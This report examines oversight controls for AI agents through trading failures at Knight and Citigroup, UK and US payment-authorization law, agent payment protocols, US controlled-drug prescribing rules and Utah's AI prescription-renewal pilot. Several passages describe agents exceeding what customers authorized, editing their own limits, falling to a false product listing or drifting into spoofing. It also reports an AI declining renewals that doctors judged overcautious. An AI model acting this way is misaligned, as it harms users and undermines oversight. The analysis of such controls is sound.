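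Authentication would not have helped, because every order came from Knight's own router running Knight's own code. Customers had asked for 212 orders and the system carried out millions, a failure of what Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call execution binding. An AI agent's enforcement point therefore has to come after the last component that can alter or multiply an action, and apply the cumulative cap there too.

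Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about a fortieth of its loss, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The chief executive's certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive had not noticed it.

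The review behind the certificate was a more serious problem. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes. It changed the system involved but did not examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The certificate identified who was accountable for the controls, but it was weak evidence that they were adequate.

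### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

No human approved the unwanted trades at Knight, whereas a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm approved them twice. Two regulators investigated the Citigroup case: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

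According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the error began on the morning of a bank holiday, when a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade. A tool for working out such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

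The trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks, which no trader can override, and 646 soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The warning about the basket's total value, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box that correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

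The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |

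By the time the trader cancelled at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including parts of orders that the controls later suspended. The total would probably have been much larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads its selling over the day. An index of European shares fell just over four per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after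 the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the mistake while looking at the firm's positions for another reason.

### When human approval stops being a check

People who receive many warnings that turn out not to matter learn to dismiss them, an effect usually called warning fatigue. Citigroup showed signs of it. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders. The warning later proved correct, as a software update had put price limits on a basket that should have had none. The trader indicated that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before the incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. These facts suggest warning fatigue, but the share of warnings that were false alarms would be better evidence.

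Fatigue does not fully explain what happened in 2022, because the final confirmation was a single box showing a figure more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader had already seen the number they expected and may have regarded the box as a formality. Citigroup relied on the trader who had made the mistake to catch it, but a second trader without that expectation would have been more likely to notice the figure.

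*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, discusses the case partly as a lesson in interface design. The FCA criticised the design of the pop-up, which mixed serious warnings with minor ones and let traders override warnings they had not seen. A better pop-up would have put the total value first and compared it with the desk's usual trades. But the system also failed open. When it could not calculate the basket's value, it issued a warning that the trader could dismiss, whereas a system that failed closed would have refused the order until the data returned.

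These details suggest when approval of an AI agent's action works as a check. The approver needs to see information that would look different if the action were wrong, and requests must be rare enough for the approver to take them seriously. For large actions, the approver should not be the person who gave the agent the task. Someone has to review the approvals afterwards, because a person who approves everything may not be checking anything. The approver also needs enough time, which is why hurried human review of military targets is so controversial.

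A hard block works even if no one is paying attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013 to limit the total value of a basket, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but the bank had not extended it to London. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the incident and lowered the London limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

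However, hard blocks catch only gross errors. Under a $4 billion limit, a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still enter a basket more than 60 times too large and receive only warnings, as long as no single stock exceeded its own limit. A much lower limit would obstruct legitimate trades, and people would press to have it raised. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by five per cent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, it raised that threshold to 15 per cent, and it did not review the threshold until after the 2022 incident.

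People must also be unable to change the limits that restrict them. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in just over a year, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it. An AI agent with permission to edit its own configuration could do the same much faster.

Hard blocks can also fail silently. In 2021 a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders, and one of its systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed first, because a check that is switched off raises no alarm. The only way to know a hard block works is to send it an order it should refuse. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without testing what happened to an order as it passed between them.

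The two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. The records were detailed enough for them to reconstruct the trader's actions almost minute by minute. The fines applied to the firm, though the UK also has a regime for holding individual senior managers responsible.

### What regulators require of AI agents in 2026

US regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. The market access rule covers every order sent to an exchange, and SEC staff said in 2014 that this includes orders generated by a computer from "a pre-programmed set of instructions". An agent that devises its own orders does not fit that phrase well, but the broker must still check its orders because the rule covers all of them.

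The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, made AI agents a new focus of its oversight report for 2026. The report's chapter *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or authorized, and reason in so many steps that their results are hard to trace. According to the consultancy iason, FINRA suggests that firms consider controls such as restricting the agent's access, tracking its actions and defining guardrails. For generative AI more broadly, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) adds logs of prompts and outputs and a record of which model version the firm used and when.

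The report creates no new rules, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* points out, but it indicates what FINRA's examiners will look at. Firms that use AI to advise customers must still supervise staff, keep records and deal fairly with those customers. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA returned to AI agents in its report for 2027 and wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

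Practice appears to lag behind. In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. Ordinary investors can now use agents too. After the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of trading by agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

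European rules also regulate the algorithm. The FCA's notice summarises the duties under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets and the basis for the UK's rules. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorize its deployment and any substantial update. The firm must also set trading limits in advance, monitor trading in real time, run automated surveillance for market manipulation, and have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. The definition of algorithmic trading includes programs that automatically determine whether to place an order, with little or no human involvement, so it easily covers an AI agent that trades.

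### How well the rules fit an agent that picks its own strategy

The limits on orders carry over well to AI agents. A $4 billion cap works the same way whether the order came from a trader, a fixed program or an agent with a new strategy. The requirement of exclusive control also carries over, since it prevents both the agent and its owner from changing the limits.

Approval before deployment is harder to apply because it assumes that the firm runs the same algorithm it tested and authorized. An agent could switch at noon from following price trends to betting on company mergers without any change to its software. If the switch counts as a substantial update, the agent must stop and wait for authorization. Otherwise, the existing approval covers a strategy that nobody tested. A firm could approve a fixed list of strategies and have the enforcement point refuse orders that fit none of them,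 but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive. The enforcement point would also have to recognise a strategy from the orders alone, which may be difficult.

The SEC expects brokers to consider a customer's trading patterns when setting limits, but an agent that keeps changing its strategy may have no stable pattern. A cautious broker would base the limit on how much the customer can afford to lose.

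Orders that are each within every limit can still cause harm. In spoofing, a trader places orders and cancels them before they execute, to mislead others about demand. An agent rewarded only for profit might start doing something similar without anyone intending it. A check on single orders would probably miss this because the offence lies in the pattern. The firm therefore has to rely on surveillance, which may come too late to prevent the harm. The limits also apply separately at each broker, so a customer whose agent trades through three brokers has three credit limits, and no broker has to add them up.

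The market access rule requires the broker to check that an account is authorized to trade and that its orders are within the broker's limits. The largest gap is that the broker does not have to check what the customer told the agent to do. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy only index funds, but the agent spends the account's savings on risky options. If the account has permission to trade options, the order can pass every check, because the login is valid and the money is there. The broker could refuse the order only if it had received the customer's instruction in a form its software could test.

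## Payments made by a customer's AI agent

A stockbroker can accept an agent's order without knowing what the customer told the agent to do. Banks in the UK and the EU work under a stricter rule, which requires the customer to approve the exact amount and recipient of most online payments. This rule is hard to apply when the agent chooses both after receiving the customer's instructions.

### Approving one amount and one payee

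The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require **strong customer authentication** for most electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are with at least two independent elements out of three: something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval also needs **dynamic linking**, which ties it to a single transaction. The technical standards under the directive, which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, set out how this works:

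1. The customer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The customer's approval generates a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the customer approved.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

A fraudster who intercepts the approval of a £90 payment to a supermarket therefore cannot send the money elsewhere. This is request binding, as the term was used earlier for AI agents.

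A standing instruction to an agent breaks the link between an authentication code and a specific amount and payee. Suppose a customer gives an agent £100 a month for groceries. At that point the agent has not picked a shop or filled a basket, so there is no payee or exact amount to link a code to. When the agent reaches a checkout a week later, the bank may ask for a fingerprint, which an agent cannot supply, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out. The bank could restore the link by sending a prompt to the customer's phone, but the customer would again be approving every purchase.

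The exemptions help only a little. Under the EU standards, a bank may skip authentication for payees on a list that the customer has approved, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for online payments of up to €30 until their total value or number reaches a limit. Some UK banks also offer variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves a named payee once and caps the amount per payment and per month. These arrangements suit an agent that always uses the same supermarket. For a £90 basket from a new seller, the most likely exemption is the one for payments that the bank judges to be low-risk, but the bank is assessing the risk of fraud, not whether the customer wanted the goods.

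### Who pays for £90 of cat food

On 9 December the agent spends £90 of its £100 on tinned cat food from an online seller. The customer has no cat and has never heard of the seller.

Under the UK regulations, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer and the bank agreed only on "up to £100 a month through this agent", the £90 cat food payment probably belongs to the series and the bank owes nothing. If they also limited the agent to four supermarkets, the customer did not consent to this payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank could refuse if the customer had been grossly negligent with the login details, unless it had skipped a legally required authentication.

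The difficult case is when the customer named the four supermarkets to the agent's provider but the bank received only the monthly limit. The customer would argue that they never agreed to pay this seller. The bank would reply that the customer consented in the agreed form, and that a private instruction to another company cannot change that. The bank probably has the better argument, but the regulations do not address the point directly.

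Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might split authorization into two stages. The first would establish whether the customer authorized the agent and within what limits, and the second would establish whether each payment stayed within those limits. The company deploying the agent might take some responsibility for the second stage. The firm considers it unclear under current law whether the customer, the developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable.

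If the payment counts as authorized, the customer starts with the loss and has to recover it from somebody else:

- *The merchant* has done nothing wrong if it delivered what the agent ordered. The customer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, and tins do not fall under the exception for food that spoils quickly. An unknown seller may simply not reply. If it sent something other than what the agent ordered, the customer can ask the bank to reverse a card payment under the card network's rules. The law that makes a credit card lender answer for a seller's breach applies only to items costing more than £100.
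- *The agent provider* must use reasonable care and skill if it supplies a service under a contract. Buying cat food for someone without a cat looks careless, but the customer would have to prove it, and few people go to court over £90.
- *The bank* may have to reimburse a customer whom a fraudster tricked into making a bank transfer. But it may deduct up to £100 from each claim unless the customer is vulnerable, which would leave nothing here, and the scheme does not cover cards. Nor is it clear that tricking an agent counts as tricking the customer. Pinsent Masons expects that regulators will have to extend the scheme to agents that someone has manipulated, for instance with a false product listing.

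A customer can take a complaint against a regulated firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. That route may not exist if the agent came from a company outside financial regulation. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found that about 26 per cent of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to redress will not apply.

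In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, the customer is liable for the full amount if someone they gave access to, such as a relative or colleague, exceeds the authority they were given.

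None of these rules was written with software in mind, but the customer pays for the purchase under either of two readings. The agent's provider may count as the person who received access, or the agent may count as the customer's own tool, in which case the customer made the payment.

| What happened | UK | US (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approved £90 to this seller | Authorized | Authorized |
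| The customer and bank agreed only a £100 monthly limit | Probably authorized | Authorized |
| They agreed a list of shops that excludes this seller | Unauthorized, so the bank refunds | Probably the customer's loss, unless the bank's own contract promises otherwise |
| A thief stole the agent's means of payment | Unauthorized; the customer usually loses at most £35 | Unauthorized; the customer's loss is usually capped at $50 or $500, depending on how soon they report it |

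The two systems differ most in the third row. In the UK, a limit the bank has accepted can shift the loss to the bank, so customers have a reason to want precise limits and banks have a reason to check them. Under Regulation E, the customer's main protection is revocation, which covers only payments made after the bank learns of it.

### What a signed mandate proves

A payment mandate, the customer's signed record of what an agent may buy, could supply the information that the bank lacked in the cat food case. Google published an open design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, with more than 60 payment and technology companies as partners. In its first version, 0.1, the grocery purchase would go roughly as follows:

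1. The agent restates the request as an *intent mandate*, such as "groceries, up to £100 in December". The mandate can list permitted sellers and products, require that the goods be refundable, and set an expiry date. The customer reads it and signs it with a key held on their phone.
2. The agent takes the request to a seller. The seller puts together a basket with the items and the price, and signs it. This *cart mandate* commits the seller to supply those goods at that price for a short time.
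3. If the customer is present, they look at the basket and sign as well. If they are away, the intent mandate from step 1 has to stand in for that signature.
4. A *payment mandate* goes to the card network and the bank. It refers to the earlier approval, gives the seller and the total, and indicates that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
5. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the customer to confirm.

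When the customer signs the basket, the result is close to dynamic linking because the signature covers one seller and one price. Version 0.1 concentrated on this case and left purchases made in the customer's absence for later. The evidence for those purchases is weaker. The bank can verify that the customer's key signed the intent mandate, that the seller's key signed the basket, that neither document has changed since, and that the £90 price is below the £100 limit.

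If a customer limits an agent to buying groceries, the payment mandate cannot be used to verify that a purchase of cat food is allowed, because it does not list the goods. Knowing that the seller is a supermarket does not settle the question, since supermarkets sell cat food, and the limit is written in ordinary English that has to be interpreted. In a dispute, the full basket would be disclosed and a person could decide whether the purchase was allowed. The signatures also do not show that the seller is honest or that nobody manipulated the agent. Someone, most naturally the bank, has to keep one running total of the agent's spending across all sellers.

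Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help online shops recognise genuine shopping agents. Shops block automated visitors because many are fraudulent, and they have no easy way to tell which are genuine. Under the protocol, an approved agent signs each request it sends to a shop, and the shop verifies the signature against a public key. The signature is tied to the shop's web address and a particular page, and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. It expires within minutes and includes a nonce to prevent reuse.

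In Visa's protocol, the agent signs but the customer and the merchant do not, so the merchant learns that a recognised agent is at the checkout but gets no proof of what the customer asked for. The bank still relies on the card details and on whatever controls the network applies to them. With this protocol, the cat food seller would have known that the agent was no impostor, but the customer's bank would not have known that the seller was outside the agent's instructions, and the customer would have learned nothing about the seller.

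Neither signature alone changes the legal requirements. A bank that accepts an intent mandate in place of strong customer authentication still has to show that the regulations allow it.

### How far people let agents go

Mills describes Visa's and Mastercard's agent payments as pilots in July 2026, and mentions another protocol from Stripe and OpenAI for purchases by agents. China is well ahead, with Alipay's system handling 120 million payments initiated by agents in one week of February 2026.

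British consumers seem interested but cautious. Research for the review, which the FCA says included a survey of more than 5,000 customers, found that one adult in five was open to AI making financial decisions for them. Interest was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments, where mistakes are harder to correct than in a grocery order. But 45 per cent saw no benefit from AI in their everyday finances, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the trade association techUK (2026) reports that only around 2 per cent are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions on their behalf. The difference between the one-in-five and 2 per cent figures is probably due largely to wording, because a person can be open to an agent that decides within limits and still want to approve the result.

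Financial firms have been cautious as well. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55 per cent of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Those figures predate most AI agents. Mills found that by July 2026 firms were piloting and introducing more autonomous systems, though most still kept a person involved.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's plans

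Mills places AI systems on a scale by what the human still does. Near the top, the human is an *approver*, who authorizes each action the AI prepares. At the very top, the human is an *observer*, who sets limits and watches the results. Dynamic linking is designed for an approver, but the customer with the grocery agent is an observer.

The review identifies several things people would need before they could rely on their agents, including a way to establish an agent's identity. The UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity, no requirement to verify one and no register of the companies that operate agents. When an agent requests a payment from a bank, therefore, nothing distinguishes it from an impersonator. Companies are filling this gap with two families of standards, one for commerce and payments and another for identity inside businesses, but the two do not work together. Mills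 expects this to harm customers, because each scheme will set its own liability rules and revoking an agent's authority on one platform may not stop it on another.

Another is delegation. Mills wants customers to be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable consent", and firms to be able to verify it in real time without asking the customer to log in again at each step. The open banking rules, which let customers share account data and make payments through other companies, already provide for consent with limits and an end date. But they are designed for a person to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that acts days or weeks later and across several firms. According to Mills, firms now have to be able to show both that the customer consented and that the action falls within a delegation that is still in force.

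The Mills Review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for agents, with minimum conditions for valid instructions, verifiable mandates and a link between the agent's identity and the customer's. Its preferred method is to write these standards into open finance, a planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance, investments and lending. The review acknowledges that agents may arrive before open finance does. A separate protocol for agents could come first or run alongside it.

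The FCA has since moved in that direction. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), it announced in October that it would develop a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. At the end of that month, four regulators including the FCA set out how existing law applies to personal agents, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). (The DRCF is the forum in which they coordinate their work on digital services.)

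On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. A bank whose customers use agents should work out how it will know it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so.

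Technology companies have to look at what their agents do, however the companies describe themselves. An agent that makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need the FCA's authorization, and one that did not need it at launch may need it later as its abilities grow. The FCA has said it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission. Six days after the guidance, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator had also described good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

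The guidance advises banks to consider their liability, but it does not specify how much of the £90 a bank would have to bear in the cat food case.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

In its January invitation for evidence, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the FCA confirmed that it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing frameworks. Two of these frameworks matter most for agents.

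The **Consumer Duty**, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to Albu, they must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The **senior managers regime** makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm. Regulators approve the people who hold the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in their area. In Bovens's terms, the regime gives the regulator an identifiable person to question and the power to impose consequences.

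The argument for keeping these rules unchanged is that they concern outcomes and people, so they apply whatever technology a firm uses. The November guidance takes this approach, keeping the firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the AI or bought it. Mills found the overall framework sound and reported that no firm wanted the accountability model changed, though firms asked for clarity about how to apply it. Legislating early is also risky, because a rule written around one protocol could commit the market to a design that turns out badly.

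Calls for new rules mostly concern payments. In March the FCA said it would consider whether regulation had to change to support payments by agents, which Payment Expert (2026) called the regulator's most concrete policy commitment on the technology so far. A month later Rusu (2026), an FCA executive, said in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that commerce through agents demanded "a fundamentally new approach". Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does, and named consent for multiple transactions and the allocation of liability among the biggest issues (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

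The two sides are largely talking about different rules. The Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime determine who answers to the regulator if a bank handles agents badly, and there is little reason to think that agents stop them from working inside a regulated bank. However, an unregulated agent provider is outside both, and firms licensed only for payment services have been outside the senior managers regime. Neither set of rules determines whether a particular payment was authorized. A customer cannot sue a bank for breaching the Consumer Duty, although the ombudsman can take the breach into account.

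Strong customer authentication is a detailed rule that requires a code specific to the payee. That test cannot be met before anyone has chosen the payee, however good outcomes are interpreted, so the argument for new rules seems right here. At a minimum, new rules would have to specify when a bank may accept a mandate instead of a fresh approval, which limits the mandate must state in a form that software can test, and who pays when an agent stays within those limits but buys the wrong thing. Pinsent Masons would also give customers rights to pause, cap or reverse what an agent does.

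How liability is settled will also affect how agents work. If a firm cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by somebody else's agent, Mills expects it to protect itself by asking the customer to confirm every step. A customer using the grocery agent would then get a phone prompt for each basket.

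## Prescribing: US controlled-drug signatures and Utah's AI renewals

US federal law requires prescribers to use two separate proofs of identity to sign each electronic prescription for a controlled substance (a drug that people may misuse or become dependent on, such as an opioid painkiller). Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI system that handles renewals for common drugs with little risk of misuse, under a plan that phases out the doctor's approval of each renewal.

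### How a doctor signs for a controlled drug

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates controlled substances. Before the DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), doctors generally had to prescribe these drugs on paper or by phone. The rules for electronic prescriptions, in Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, amount to a full authorization design.

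Suppose a doctor in a small clinic wants to prescribe oxycodone, an opioid. The doctor has a state licence and a personal DEA registration. To sign electronically, the doctor also needs a credential from a company that the federal government has approved to check identities. Under the DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023), these companies may issue credentials only to people whose identity they have confirmed.

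The credential proves who the doctor is but does not give them the right to sign. One person at the clinic must first enter the doctor in the software's list of signers, and a second must approve the entry with two-factor authentication. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the approver must also be allowed to sign such prescriptions. Hospitals need two people as well, but neither has to be a prescriber. An IT administrator like the one who gave the dose-changing agent its powers in the earlier example could not create a signer alone. The clinic must withdraw signing rights on the day it discovers that a doctor's registration has lapsed or that someone has stolen the credential.

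A nurse then types the prescription. The software shows the doctor the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions, and the doctor marks the prescription as ready. Under the eCFR's *Additional requirements for two-factor authentication*, the doctor signs with two of the three kinds of proof that UK and EU banks accept for online payments. If one is a device (a token), it must be separate from the computer.

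Completing this step counts as the legal signature, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The software must clearly label the step as signing, seal the contents with a digital signature and archive them. It may not send an unsigned prescription. If someone changes a required detail after the doctor has marked the prescription as ready, the doctor must review it again. The doctor can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are all for the same patient.

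A second digital seal, added when the prescription reaches the pharmacy or just before, lets an investigator compare what the doctor signed with what the pharmacist received. If any of the required contents change in transit, the prescription is invalid. The doctor's software also keeps a protected log of who created, altered, signed and sent each prescription, and of every change to the list of signers.

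None of this shows that the patient needs oxycodone, so the law also makes a second professional responsible. The prescriber is responsible for prescribing properly, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" and faces penalties for knowingly filling a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose, even if the signature is valid. The pharmacist has a separate licence to lose and often works for a different business, so this check is more independent than the EU's double check on face matches, where both people may come from the same organisation.

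### What an AI agent may prepare

Staff may enter all the details of a controlled-drug prescription, but only the registered prescriber may sign it. An AI agent could easily do the staff's part by reading the patient's record, proposing a drug and dose, and filling in the form for the prescriber to sign. The agent could not sign the prescription itself, because it has no registration and the prescriber is not allowed to let anyone else use their signing token or password.

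Under the eCFR, a doctor who fails to secure these credentials can lose their registration. A doctor who does not report a lost credential within one business day may also be held responsible for anything someone else signs with it. Connecting the credential to an agent would break the rules even if the agent prescribed well.

The separation protects patients only if the doctor reads the prescription before signing. The software has to display it but cannot make the doctor think about it, and a busy doctor has little reason to check an agent that has been right 200 times. Citigroup's trader also had the correct figure on the screen and still made the mistake. The ban on signing for several patients at once slows the doctor down, and personal liability is a reason to stay alert. But both take up doctors' time, and Utah is running its pilot because doctors are short of time.

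### Utah's waiver

Doctronic offers video visits with doctors and a chatbot that answers health questions. In its proposal to Utah, it argued that doctors often renew long-term prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and that software could do the same. State law reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals. But in 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a limited trial if the profession's regulator agrees.

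The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement lets the AI authorize renewals for 12 months but does not license it. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The policy office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

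A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

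The list has about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

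Under the original plan, a doctor licensed in Utah would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every renewal after the pharmacy received it. From then on, they would review a 5 to 10 per cent sample each month. The office has since tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before doctors can switch to reviewing renewals afterwards. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

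### What the results show

Seven months after the launch, each renewal still needed a doctor's approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting approval by either doctor as agreement raises the rate to 97 per cent, the figure Nonalgorithmic attributes to the company's public statements.

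The lower figure matters more for the later phases. In about one in eleven recommendations, a doctor wanted more information before approving the prescription. Once doctors review prescriptions after they are issued, the patient may have the tablets before anyone asks for that information. The second doctor usually thought the question unnecessary, but judged the case on the information the AI had gathered, so the second doctor's agreement with the AI is weak evidence about whether the AI missed anything. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

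The AI declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered 31 per cent of those decisions too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whom the AI needlessly turned away, but agreement rates measured before the change would be weaker evidence of how the tuned system performs.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company figures reported to the state and cited by Nonalgorithmic. If only those renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two of the nine drug groups in the agreement could have reached it by the end of September. The initial 12 months ended in October. The office may grant extensions, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as available on 19 November.

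Utah has also authorized Legion Health to use AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health has approval for an AI that issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 500 patients' afterwards. Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the office requires at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors before relaxing the review. Full human review must resume after any severe adverse event.

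### Objections from doctors and security testers

Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In a letter that April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, who pointed to the blood thinners on the list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

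The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the pilot on the ground that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. But the pilot is meant to test whether that review can stop, so the defence didn't address the board's worry about the later phases. The response also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

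The American Medical Association has also objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't affect whether a patient's health has changed since the last prescription.

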